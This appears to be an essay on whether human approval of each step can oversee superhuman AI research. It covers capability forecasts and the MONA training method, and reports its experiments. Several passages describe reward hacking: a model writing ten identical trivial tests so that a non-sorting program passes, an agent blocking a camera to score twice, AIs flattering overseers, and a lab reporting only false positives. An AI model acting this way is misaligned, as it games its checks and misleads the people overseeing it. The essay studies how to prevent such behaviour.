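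This makes it important to know which abilities matter for which purpose. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, argues that people who compare us to gorillas rarely say which of a machine's capacities would give it power over us. They go from "better at a task" to "generally smarter" to "able to pursue a future of its own choosing" as if these were one claim, though each needs its own evidence. Even careful definitions of intelligence measure different things. The AI researcher François Chollet proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, while OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at economically valuable work, so a system could do well by one standard and badly by the other.

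The history of our own species gives some support to Brock's complaint. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich as saying that chimpanzees do better than people on some tests of working memory and reaction speed. People seem to owe their power largely to learning from one another, which those tests don't measure. But the complaint has less force against Bostrom, who uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at finding means to an end, as Brock acknowledges. More of that skill would plausibly give an AI more power, although how much would also depend on the resources it could use.

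An uneven profile of abilities helps overseers in some ways. The AI in the lidar project might design an excellent laser but overlook that the sensor has to fit behind the front grille of a car. A person who knows far less about optics could catch this before anyone ordered the prototypes. Approval is most useful when the overseer is strong where the AI is weak, and it then improves the research as well as making it safer.

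But uneven abilities also make an AI's work harder to judge, because experience with people becomes a poor guide. An engineer who talks sensibly about optics probably knows some basic electronics, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that you can't infer much about an AI's general abilities from its success or failure on one task. They discuss image classifiers, programs that label pictures, which can go badly wrong when someone alters a picture in ways that people can't see. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 suggested that the programs were responding consistently to features of the data that are invisible to people, whereas critics had concluded that they had no real grasp of what they were labelling. An overseer who treats every strange answer as a blunder will therefore reject some good proposals, and one who is impressed by a brilliant proposal may approve the next without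 checking it properly.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks we lack adequate tests of AI. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduces an interview in which Mitchell describes AI as a form of "alien intelligence" and suggests adapting the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals. It mentions the cautionary case of Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. The horse was watching for slight changes in the questioner's posture when it reached the right number, and it failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

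Similarly, an AI that has learned which proposals its overseer likes could appear to have good scientific judgement. One way to check would be to have it predict the results of experiments that neither it nor the overseer has seen, and compare its predictions with the recorded results.

### Whether thinking is what limits research

Even an AI that was better than people at every kind of thinking might not speed up research very much. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. Nobody, however clever, could discover how cells age just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Researchers have to get the data from experiments, which take days, months or years on living things because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Simulations can help researchers choose what to try,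 but they run faster than the real process only because they leave something out, so researchers still have to test them against reality.

If experiments take up most of a project's time, careful approval adds little delay. Suppose a project needs twenty experiments, each lasting four weeks, and an AI does the thinking in almost no time. The project would take 80 weeks. An overseer who spends one working day on each proposal would add 20 working days, or four weeks, making the project 5% longer. The delay is even smaller if the overseer can review the next proposal while the current experiment is running. The twenty reviews together take as long as one experiment, so they save time overall if they prevent two useless ones.

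The same reviews slow a project much more when experiments are quick. If each experiment takes a day, as many software tests do, the reviews double the project's length. Pure mathematics often has no experiments to wait for. Kelly argues that inventing more intelligent machines also takes experiments and trial and error, so an AI couldn't make itself smarter by thought alone. But many experiments in AI research run on computers, and some are short enough that waiting for an overseer's working hours would become the main delay.

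Kelly also underestimates what better thinking can do with existing data and equipment. He writes that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would "know nothing new" without a particle collider. Better thinkers can choose more informative experiments and find more in old data. Einstein's general theory of relativity, for example, explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades.

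Suppose a more capable AI realises that five of the twenty experiments would answer the question. With a day's review for each, the project now takes 21 weeks. But if the overseer can't see why the other fifteen are unnecessary and insists on them, it takes 84. Nearly all of the extra time is spent running those fifteen experiments rather than reviewing their proposals. Insisting might still be sensible, because the AI could be wrong about the fifteen and running them would reveal this.

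The argument about experiments therefore shows that reviewing proposals can add little delay, but not that overseers will approve the right ones. Kelly himself expects AI to accelerate discovery significantly, partly because it will "ask questions no human would ask". Overseers would probably find it especially hard to predict whether such questions are worth answering.

### Where superhuman work might stay understandable

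Overseers may be able to follow an AI's reasoning more often in some fields than in others. In *davidmanheim's shortform*, the LessWrong user davidmanheim writes that superintelligence could be bounded, so that its work remains mostly within human understanding, or it could keep improving until people can't understand it at all. Chess looks bounded to davidmanheim, because people can watch AlphaZero's games and mostly see what it is doing. Go is less clear. Commentators at first suspected that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had made a mistake on move 37 of a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol. davidmanheim isn't sure whether the move is impossible for experts to understand or belongs to a new style that they have since learned.

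In some fields, a good solution has to be understandable. An AI planning a city for human residents could give them efficient subways and walkable streets, but a plan that residents couldn't understand would be a bad one, however ingenious. An overseer who couldn't understand it either would be right to withhold approval for that reason alone.

Music is a harder case, because a superhuman composer might break the usual rules and still move people, but it might also write something that sounds to them like static. davidmanheim wonders whether a work of genius that no human could appreciate is a coherent idea. Gwern, a commenter, replies that people could at least test whether the static had structure by seeing whether other programs could predict or compress it. An overseer could use this test without understanding the music, though it wouldn't show whether the structure was useful.

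Gwern also doubts that chess is as understandable as it looks. Computers have worked out perfect play for positions with only a few pieces left, and some of the wins take fifty moves. People can look up each move, but often the only explanation is that the computer checked every alternative. davidmanheim answers that this is exhaustive search, which doesn't depend on intelligence. It works with a handful of chess pieces, but there are far too many possible viruses or nanomachines to check them all. If finding good designs required exhaustive search, a superintelligence couldn't find them either, but if insights like move 37 are common in those fields, it could find designs that people don't understand.

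Another commenter expects that people could understand even a cure for ageing if someone taught them how it worked. davidmanheim thinks this assumes what it is meant to show, because the cure might look like a random set of actions that happens to produce the right result. It might also do harm that appears only decades later. An AI with enough insight into the body might be able to rule out such harm without a decades-long trial, but overseers who couldn't follow its reasoning would have to trust the AI or run the trial.

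## Attempts to measure the gap in units of human difference

Forecasters who want something more precise than comparisons to chimpanzees or ants sometimes measure the capability gap in units of human difference. They take the difference in ability between two people, such as an ordinary researcher and the best one at the same company, and estimate how many such differences separate the best person from an AI. People can debate the resulting numbers, but they are meaningful only if the scale used for human ability also applies beyond the human range.

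### Twice the distance from the median to the best

In April 2025, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario of how AI might overtake people. One of its supplements, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), uses the gap between an AI company's best and median researchers as a unit. It defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one that exceeds the company's best researcher by twice that gap, works 30 times faster and runs in 30 times as many copies. Its definition of superintelligence applies the same factor of two to every cognitive task, but uses the gap between the best and median members of a whole profession.

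They measured distance as a ratio of skill. Suppose the best researcher gets four times as much out of each experiment as the median one. An AI twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median would get 16 times (4 × 4) as much as the best researcher and 64 times as much as the median.

The AI Futures Project revised the definition in December 2025. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) keeps the factor of two but measures distance in standard deviations, which describe how widely a group spreads around its average. To place an AI on this scale, one imagines drawing more and more researchers from the process that produced the company's real ones, until it is clear what fraction of them the AI would beat. The normal distribution, or bell curve, converts that fraction into standard deviations above the median. The revision also drops the requirement for 30 times the speed and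 30 times the copies, so the definition now measures only quality. If the logarithm of skill follows a bell curve, the old and new measures of distance agree, because equal numbers of standard deviations then correspond to equal ratios of skill.

The new unit grows with the number of people compared, so a company could raise the bar for superintelligence by hiring more people of the same kind. The best of a thousand people typically stands about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, which puts the superintelligent researcher at 9.3. The best of two million stands at about 5, which raises that to 15. The group partly addressed this in its definition of general superintelligence, which takes the "median professional" to be the person who would be in the middle if everyone who took the SATs, the American university entrance tests, had trained for the job.

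The ratio of four is close to the group's estimate for research taste, its term for skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Lifland says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the estimate comes mostly from surveys. He raised it from 3.7 to 4 in the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) after seeing early results from a new test of research taste. The definition squares this ratio, so a small error in it changes the required ability a lot. If the true ratio is 3, the AI has to be 9 times as good as the best researcher, and if it is 5, 25 times as good.

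### Rank, standard deviations and imaginary Earths

*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (Redwood Research, June 2025), starts with a given amount of AI progress and asks how much ability it would add. It measures progress in effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. For example, effective compute rises tenfold if a new training method gives the same results as the old one would have given with ten times the computation. Greenblatt's median guess is that AI companies would make six of these tenfold gains in the first year after AI takes over AI research, if they went as fast as possible.

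Greenblatt offers two models of what each tenfold gain would bring. Both include three times as many copies and 1.25 times the speed, but they measure quality differently. In the rank model, the AI's rank among human professionals improves 20-fold, so an AI equal to the 1,000th-best software engineer becomes equal to the 50th-best. Once the AI is the best, a further tenfold improvement in rank makes it as good as the best engineer from ten Earths. In the other model, which Greenblatt prefers, the AI gains about 1.2 standard deviations within its profession.

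Greenblatt uses a profession with two million members to show what standard deviations mean in practice. The table gives the positions up to 7 standard deviations, and its last two rows extend the same calculation. A "copy of the field" is another two million people from the same population.

| Standard deviations above the median | Position in a field of two million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000th |
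| 2 | about 50,000th |
| 4 | about 63rd |
| 5 | just above the best person |
| 6 | best person in 500 copies of the field |
| 7 | best person in 400,000 copies |
| 9 | best person in about 4 trillion copies |
| 11 | best person in about 2.6 × 10²¹ copies |

Greenblatt assumes that when AI takes over AI research, it will be half a standard deviation below the best people in that field and one below the best in other sciences. In the other sciences, it would start at 4 standard deviations, level with about the 63rd-best person. Six gains of 1.2 would then take it to about 11.

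In a normal distribution, about one person in 5 × 10²⁷ is that far above the median. About 100 billion people have ever lived, so rerunning human history a billion times would almost certainly not produce such a person. The result is also very sensitive to small changes in the inputs. In AI research, where Greenblatt's AI starts half a standard deviation higher, the same calculation multiplies the number of copies by about 300, but nobody could estimate the inputs that precisely.

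Greenblatt expects human variation to end at around 7 to 9 standard deviations, because of the physical limits of the brain. Beyond that, "the best person in so many copies of the field" no longer describes anyone who could exist. For comparison, American men average about 176 cm in height, with a standard deviation of about 7 cm, so a man of 2.5 metres would be practically impossible if heights followed a bell curve. Robert Wadlow, who died in 1940, was 2.72 metres tall because an overactive pituitary gland had kept him growing. An AI at 11 standard deviations would likewise owe its position to something other than ordinary human variation. The figure of 11 would still mean that the AI was far better than anyone alive, but an overseer could learn little from it about what the AI was like to work with.

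The rank model gives a much lower estimate: after the same six gains, the AI is the best in about a million copies of a typical research field, which corresponds to about 7 standard deviations and might be humanly possible. Greenblatt thinks this model is probably more accurate close to the level of the best people but understates the pace of progress above it. The evidence is Go, where the best program that developers could now build would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. This is a good reason to expect that AI can go far beyond human variation in some fields, but it is weaker evidence about research, because a Go program can play itself millions of times and learn immediately who won.

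The figure of 1.2 also has what Greenblatt calls huge error bars. It rests partly on exams taken by GPT-3.5 and by GPT-4, which had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. GPT-4 was ahead by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT and 1.9 on a calculus exam, with several others in between. One of AlphaGo Zero's training runs suggests 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold gain, and a comparison of human brain size with IQ suggests 2 to 6. Even at 2 per tenfold gain, the AI would finish at 16 instead of 11.

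Greenblatt also tries a method that avoids effective compute. Suppose AI takes two years to go from the level of a company's median employee to that of its few best researchers, a distance of about 3 standard deviations. Five more years' worth of progress at that rate would add 7.5 standard deviations. But if covering the first distance took the equivalent of three years, the same five years would add only 5. The first result is close to 7.2, but the match is weak evidence because the inputs are illustrative guesses.

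A large lead in standard deviations may also bring little advantage, as in a simple game like tic-tac-toe. In AI research, the best people seem to achieve much more than the median researcher, which suggests that extra ability still helps at the top of the human range. But Greenblatt thinks it plausible that the benefit of extra ability falls sharply a little above that range.

The estimates of speed and number are also guesses, but they are easier to interpret. Greenblatt's AI starts as 20,000 copies, each working at 50 times human speed, and ends as 20 million copies at 200 times human speed. The final 20 million could do as much work as 4 billion people. An overseer who takes one day to consider a proposal would hold up a copy that could have done 200 days' worth of thinking in that time.

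### How wide the human range is

All these measures use the differences between people as their unit, so what they imply depends on how large those differences are. If Yudkowsky is right to put the village idiot and Einstein close together, an AI should pass from one to the other quickly, and several such differences beyond Einstein might not be very far. The writer Scott Alexander had found this convincing, but in his 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, he was puzzled that computers in one field after another had taken decades to get from mediocre human performance to the best.

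Chess has the longest record. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a program reached beginner level, a rating of about 800, in 1957. Deep Blue won its match against Garry Kasparov in 1997, but no program had a higher rating than the best human until 2006, when Rybka reached 2902, so crossing the human range took about 49 years. By 2020 the best program was rated 3558. These figures imply that programs gained about 43 points a year within the human range and about 47 a year above it. The early ratings are unreliable, but nothing in the record suggests that the level of the best human player was a natural barrier, or that progress sped up sharply once programs had passed it.

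AI took more than 30 years to cross the range of human ability in Go. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that programs were already better than beginners by 1987 and overtook the best players in 2017. In backgammon, the crossing took about two decades, according to AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*. It found few clear cases in which the crossing took only years, and most of those were in easy or narrow tasks such as arithmetic.

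One explanation Alexander considers, from Katja Grace, is that harmful mutations make people differ a lot in ability even if their brains are built to nearly the same design, as breaking a random part of a machine can make it much worse. Alexander accepts that this explains why people differ, but doesn't think it explains why the gap between a mouse and an average person isn't still far larger than the gap between people. Another possibility is that brains are badly suited to chess, so a weak player uses only a tiny part of the brain's power on it. But driving uses skills that brains evolved for, such as recognising objects and judging movement, and self-driving cars also seemed to be stuck between the worst and best human drivers. A third possibility is that computers could be far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, and average out somewhere in between. This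 fits the uneven abilities of real AIs, but Alexander finds it surprising that the average would land within the human range so often.

The remaining explanation is that the human range is enormous. Alexander imagines a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that gained points steadily would spend most of its development between the village idiot and Einstein. Alexander thinks this fits the data well but finds it shocking. It would also mean that evolution covered that distance in a short time, which suggests, worryingly, that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design exists.

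Part of the puzzle may come from counting beginners. The same person can be rated 800 at chess and, after fifteen years of practice, 2400. The time AI Impacts measures from beginner to champion therefore reflects what people gain by training as well as their differences in talent. Training can account for a lot of the distance even in simple tasks. In sorting photographs into categories, AI took three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one (AI Impacts, 2020). Greenblatt's standard deviations compare people who already work in the same profession, so they probably describe a much shorter distance than the one chess programs covered in 49 years.

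The time AI takes to cross the human range also depends on how fast the field is moving. Greenblatt notes that a version of AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human player to somewhat above the best in 25 hours of a single training run. The range of human skill in Go had not narrowed, but the developers had found a much better method and had much faster computers.

AI has improved much faster at mathematics than it did at board games. OpenAI announced the models o1-preview, o1 and o3 between September and December 2024, and Greenblatt estimates that each was about one standard deviation better than the last on the AIME, a competition for strong American school students. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard in July 2024, and systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold a year later. By late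 2026, AI was proving new theorems in research mathematics, having gone from the level of very talented teenagers to that of professional researchers in a little over two years. That span is only part of the human range, since even a silver medallist is far better at mathematics than most adults.

AI research may be the next field in which AI passes through the range of human ability. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions preliminary results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that AI that could replace a team of the world's best AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They had adjusted their model to fit new evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research. In a typical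 run of the adjusted model, AI had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026, and the median date for matching the best was February 2027. Some of their simpler extrapolations give dates as late as mid-2028. AI's slow passage through the human range in chess and Go is therefore a poor reason to expect that overseers will have decades to get used to AI researchers of roughly human ability.

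### Performance is not the same as legibility

These units measure how well an AI performs, which doesn't reliably indicate how hard its reasoning would be for an overseer to follow. Experts can follow most of AlphaZero's moves, even though its rating is about 600 points above any human player's. But they can't explain some of the endgame wins that computers find by exhaustive search.

The same could happen in the lidar project. Suppose two AIs are both 11 standard deviations above the median at choosing laser designs. One finds a neglected effect in the physics of the laser, and an engineer who reads its two-page calculation can see why the design should work. The other compares millions of simulated designs and picks one because it resembles those that did well, in a way the AI can't put into words. Despite the equal scores, an overseer could approve the first proposal on its merits but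 would have to rely on the second AI's record to approve the other.

The units are more useful for estimating how much research ability human supervision could lose. If the best human researcher gets four times as much from an experiment as the median one, an AI that meets the AI Futures Project's definition gets as much from one experiment as the best researcher gets from 16. An overseer who approved only the experiments that the best researcher would have chosen would lose this entire advantage and keep only what the AI gains from working faster and in greater numbers. An overseer who could recognise a good experiment without being able to think of it would keep much more.

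## The case that approving each step can support frontier research

An overseer who can recognise a good experiment without being able to think of it could let an AI do better research than the overseer could do alone. Supporters of step-by-step approval rely on this possibility. The most developed version of their idea is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Its inventors hope that an AI trained this way could become much better than people at research while learning only the long-term plans that people would expect to work.

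### Three proposals with one name

MONA grew out of work on "process supervision", a name for at least three different proposals. In Ought's version, people build a system by dividing a task, such as reviewing the evidence on a drug, into small pieces that they understand, and they supervise how the system does each piece. They don't train the whole system on its final result. This would work for research only if research can be divided in this way, which experimenters have tried to test.

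Other researchers used the name for feedback on lines of reasoning. Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) checked each line of a model's solution to a maths problem, as well as the final answer. This helps to locate mistakes, but it doesn't determine how training uses the feedback. If the AI still learns to maximise its total reward, its early steps get credit for later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the AI then learns a process that looks good and also leads to a high final score, and that this process can include reward hacking the overseer can't detect.

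MONA developed from the proposal to approve steps in foresight, before their results are known, as in Byrnes's lidar project. Paul Christiano described AIs directed by approval in 2014, and Karnofsky later explained a version to Byrnes. David Lindner, one of MONA's inventors, told Daniel Filan in episode 43 of the AXRP podcast (2025) that the team had set out to study process supervision and first had to work out what people meant by it.

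### What MONA changes in training

MONA removes the later rewards from the total that ordinary reinforcement learning maximises, and puts the overseer's approval, A, in their place. For the first step of a task, the two objectives are:

| Training method | What training tries to maximise |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | r₁ + (γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …) |
| MONA | r₁ + A₁ |

r₁ is the reward for the current step. The part in brackets is the reward from all later steps, averaged over the ways the task might go. A₁ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. At the second step MONA maximises r₂ + A₂, and so on. Most steps in a research project achieve nothing by themselves, so nearly all of the reward would come from approval.

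Both methods can produce an AI that acts with the future in mind. In what MONA's inventors call foresight via optimisation, the steps before a late success get credit for it. In foresight via reward, the overseer predicts which steps will help and rewards those. MONA uses the second, so the plan to test a car sensor only in dry daylight would get the credit that the overseer thinks it deserves as a plan, and none for the sensor later passing the test.

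So only the training is "myopic". The AI can still propose a ten-year programme, explain what each year is for, and earn a high reward if the overseer finds the programme convincing. The change is also easy to make. Developers record the AI's attempts at a task, cut each attempt into single steps, add the overseer's approval to each step's reward, and train as usual.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an AI an incentive to influence every later situation and reward, while MONA gives it an incentive to influence only the present ones. These include the overseer's present opinion, so an AI trained with MONA can still gain by exaggerating the merits of a proposal. Chatbots that flatter their users show that this happens in practice. MONA also can't rule out that an AI acquires its own goals in some other way and makes long-term plans to achieve them.

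Another of their proofs concerns whether MONA can produce an AI better than its overseer. Suppose an expert, left alone, would run experiment A and finish the project successfully 40% of the time. The AI suggests experiment B, which the expert would never have thought of. After seeing the suggestion, the expert estimates that they would succeed 60% of the time if they continued from there. An AI that imitated the expert would run A, while MONA trains it to run B. If the expert's estimates are accurate, an AI that always takes the step with the highest estimate will do at least as well overall as the expert.

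This proves that approval doesn't have to limit an AI to its overseer's level. It doesn't establish how far above that level the AI could get, and it depends on the expert correctly judging steps they would never have taken themselves, where real experts are probably least reliable.

### Why approval must not come from results

If the overseer tries to improve a prediction by waiting to see what happens, A₁ will contain the later rewards that MONA was meant to remove. Suppose the overseer of the lidar project graded the test plan only after the sensor passed its test. The plan would get a high grade because the sensor passed, and the AI would again learn to write weak plans.

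Approving a step based on its predicted outcome can lead to reward hacking, just as rewarding its actual outcome can. In an experiment on loan decisions, MONA prevented reward hacking when a language model judged the AI's first step directly, but not when a fixed copy of the AI finished the task and the approval was based on the result's score.

Many current methods work out their feedback on steps from results. *PEARL* (2026), for example, trains AIs to carry out long tasks, such as operating a set of apps. It collects patterns of behaviour that recur in failed attempts, discards those that also occur in successful ones, and penalises steps that match the rest. This improved performance on two sets of test tasks. But if a weak test plan regularly led to a pass, it would also appear in successful attempts, so the method would not penalise it.

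In training, the overseer must not reward or penalize a step for what it turned out to cause, but can consider the results of earlier steps when judging the next one. If the first prototype of the laser overheats, the overseer should take this into account before approving forty more. The project can therefore still learn from its experiments in the usual way.

Deciding how to produce the approval is still difficult. In the safest arrangement that Farquhar and colleagues describe, overseers ask whether a step would help them finish the project themselves. This would rule out a good step whenever the overseers couldn't carry out the rest of the plan. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better for overseers to predict how useful the step will be if the AI continues the work. For harder cases, overseers could consult a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market,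 where people bet on outcomes.

Better predictions can be dangerous if they are only about the score. Traders in a market on whether the lidar sensor will pass might bet on a pass because they notice that the test plan is weak. The overseer would see a high price and approve the plan without knowing why the traders were confident. Filan describes this as a problem of partial knowledge, in which the overseer foresees the success but not the cheating behind it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the pass has no reason to reward the weak plan, and one who sees how the AI would get the pass will reject it.

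Lindner accepted that a prediction market could fail in this way, but thought people who judge a plan by thinking it through would rarely be in this position. That seems plausible for a test plan, which a careful reader can compare with the conditions on a real road. The argument is less reassuring when the AI proposes to hand work to another program or company. Filan's example is an overseer who can tell that the other program will probably achieve its target but can't tell how.

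### What the experiments found

The clearest test of MONA used a programming task with two steps. Farquhar and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, a short problem and had it write ten tests, each with an input and the correct output. The model then wrote a program to pass them. A separate copy of the model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. The program's score was the fraction of the tests it passed, minus a penalty for length. This score counted ten times as much as the score for the tests. The researchers also ran the programs on better tests, not used in training, to check whether they worked.

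Gemini was already good at problems like these, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for training to improve it. They trained it ten times with each method, using the same rewards. The methods differed only in whether the program's score also counted towards the earlier step of writing the tests.

After about 500 rounds of training, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was cheating consistently. When asked for a program to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged. That program passed every test and was eight characters shorter than one that sorted the list, which reduced its length penalty by 0.016 points. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list.

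On average, ordinary reinforcement learning produced higher scores than MONA on the model's own tests, but much lower scores on the better tests. Farquhar and colleagues also found a possible early sign of the problem. After 300 to 400 rounds, both models could write a correct program to capitalise the first and last letters of each word in a text. But the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning tested its program only on single words and an empty text, while the model trained with MONA also used whole sentences.

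Supervision did not reduce real ability in this experiment, since the model trained with MONA programmed better than the one trained ordinarily. But the researchers had chosen a task on which ordinary training was likely to go wrong, and Lindner agrees that the setup doesn't resemble how anyone would build a programming agent. The experiment shows that MONA can remove a particular fault, but it shows little about how much MONA would reduce performance on a task where the final score is reliable.

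The result also depends on the overseer having some preference for good steps. Filan asked why the model trained with MONA didn't write trivial tests too, since they were just as correct as good ones. Lindner replied that the model scoring the tests probably scored thorough ones slightly higher despite its instructions, and that the team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. This may resemble human oversight, since a person would find ten identical tests strange without necessarily knowing what was wrong. But if an overseer sees no difference between a good step and the first half of a cheat, MONA gives the AI no reason to choose the good one.

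MONA doesn't help when the AI can cheat within one step. Some of the programs in this experiment listed the expected answer to each test, and the researchers relied on the length penalty to discourage this. They argue that single-step cheating is usually easier to catch, because an AI has fewer ways to mislead an overseer in one step than in ten.

Camera Dropbox is a simple computer game used to study longer tasks. The AI moves around a grid of sixteen squares and is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns a point for each box and loses a hundredth of a point per move. The game ends when a camera pointed at the hole detects a box falling in. The AI can score twice by first pushing a box in front of the camera to block its view, then getting both boxes into the hole. The approval came from a program that had worked out the best way to play as intended.

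With MONA, the AI pushed in one box and stopped. The researchers then gradually increased the number of later moves whose rewards counted towards each choice, which brought the method closer to ordinary reinforcement learning. The more moves they counted, the more often the AI blocked the camera. They also added random errors to the approval. When the errors were large, they had to count more moves for the AI to do the task reliably, but there was still a range of move counts at which it performed well without cheating. So, at least in this game, researchers can trade safety against performance by changing how many moves they count.

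That trade-off does not always hold. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with two paths, one earning 1, −10 and 100 points over three steps, and the other −1, 10 and −100. An AI that counts only the first step takes the first path and ends with 91 points. An AI that counts the first two steps takes the second path, because they total 9 points rather than −9, and ends with −91. A longer view can therefore lead to a worse result. An AI with a short view can also begin a long cheat by accident if the first step happens to look good.

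The safe range also depended on how hard cheating was. In another version of the game, the AI needed up to three boxes to block the camera, and the more it needed, the further ahead it could look without learning to cheat. Designers of a real system wouldn't know how many steps the easiest cheat takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

Another experiment was inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues had pairs of AIs bid against each other in a series of auctions, expecting ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The AIs tried various ways of cooperating but settled on bidding up to their limits with or without MONA, so there was no cheating to prevent.

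*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a later study, tests MONA with imperfect approval. Heath first confirmed the original result from DeepMind's published data. A neural network trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of games, while one trained with MONA never cheated and played as intended in 99.9%. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with approval from two simple models trained on recorded games to predict intended play and cheating. In the best run with these models, the AI still never cheated, but it played as intended in only 11.9% of games.

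This would be a very large loss of performance from oversight, but the comparison isn't fair to the learned overseer. Heath trained the AI for 1,536 steps, whereas DeepMind's runs lasted about a million, so the AI may have had too little practice. The short training also makes the absence of cheating weak evidence, because an AI that fails at nearly everything has few opportunities to cheat. Longer runs could restore its performance, bring back the cheating, or both.

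A more basic limitation of the original game result as a guide to research is that the approval came from a program that already played perfectly, and nobody has such a program for an unsolved problem. The random errors made the approval less accurate, but human overseers would probably make systematic errors, such as underrating anything unfamiliar. An experiment to test whether people can supervise research beyond their own ability would need an overseer who is worse at the task than the AI could become.

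Filan proposed an experiment: train a program to play the board game Go using approval from another program that plays only as well as a strong amateur. If the new program became far stronger than its overseer, this would be direct evidence that approval can take an AI well beyond the overseer's ability. Lindner liked the idea and thought free software made it feasible, though Filan expected it to need a lot of computing power. Lindner's priority was to test MONA on realistic language-model agents, which had become much easier to train since the project began.

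### What approval could allow in research

The hope that approval would be enough for research depends mainly on proposals being easier to judge than to write. Lindner told Filan that judging them is far easier, and that students often present great ideas their adviser wouldn't have had. An AI trained on such judgements might therefore become a much better researcher than the person judging it, and better still if the judges were leading experts.

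An overseer with imperfect judgement could still gain from choosing among an AI's ideas. Suppose an AI thinks of a thousand experiments that are no better on average than the overseer's own, and that their real value follows a bell curve. An overseer with perfect judgement would pick one about three standard deviations above the average. If the overseer's scores had a correlation of only 0.5 with real value, the pick would typically be half as far above the average, but still better than nine in ten of the overseer's own ideas. The calculation assumes that the overseer's mistakes are unrelated to how original an idea is. If the best ideas are also the strangest, the overseer might reject most of them.

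Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the AI could explain why its step is a good idea before the overseer judges it, so the overseer doesn't have to rely on a first impression. For the lidar project, it could set out the physics of the unfamiliar laser, answer questions and show how the range follows from the power. However, training would then reward persuasive explanations, which makes cheating within a single step more likely. Overseers could reduce this risk by having someone else look for faults in the explanation.

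They could also commission forecasts, hold a prediction market or have a team spend thousands of hours studying where a step would lead. This work can take place during training, so it doesn't have to keep up with the AI's normal pace. It would be expensive, since spending 1,000 hours on each of a hundred proposals would take fifty people about a year. Developers could train another model on the team's verdicts and use it to judge the remaining steps, but that model would be a learned overseer like Heath's and might also lose much of the team's foresight.

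Since MONA is a training method, the AI doesn't necessarily have to wait for permission after training. It could keep its advantages in speed and number, for example by reading every paper on lasers in an afternoon or running thousands of simulations at once. It could also propose ideas that are new to everyone, as long as it can justify them. Developers could still require people to approve the AI's actions during real projects, but this would cause delays.

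The length of a step affects how much freedom the AI has. Lindner points out that most training of chatbots on human ratings already resembles MONA, because it rewards one response at a time. For a research agent, the equivalent might be to let it work for an hour and then judge whether its approach is promising, whereas ordinary training would let it work for a day and score the result. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the AI couldn't do catastrophic harm or set up something that people couldn't undo. More capable AIs can do more in an hour, however, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that strongly superhuman systems might need very short steps.

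Approval has a further advantage when a research question has no result to train on in time. Ought pointed out that this is true of many questions, such as how to prepare for the economy of 2050. Developers can then train only on approval or on some measure that is available sooner, such as whether reviewers liked the report, and training on that measure may teach the AI to please reviewers. Oversight should therefore limit research least where results are slow or hard to measure.

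Even when research produces quick results, they can be misleading. Heath gives the example of an automated laboratory rewarded for statistically significant findings. If it tests twenty useless compounds, each with a 5% chance of appearing to work, it has a 64% chance of at least one false success. Training on results would reward it for running many tests and reporting only the one that appeared to work, or for stopping an experiment as soon as the numbers looked good. An overseer who judged the plan before seeing any data could reject these methods. Heath warns, though, that an overseer who cared only about correct procedure might be too restrictive for the laboratory to discover anything.

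MONA's inventors concede that, even when it works as intended, it prevents an AI from learning excellent strategies that nobody can understand, as well as harmful ones. They write that move 37 of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thinks this example makes MONA look worse than it is. Lee Sedol took the move seriously as soon as he saw it, and the commentators found it unusual but soon seemed to follow the idea. Filan thinks some of the new opening moves that programs discovered are better examples, since experts may need to look about ten moves ahead to see why they work.

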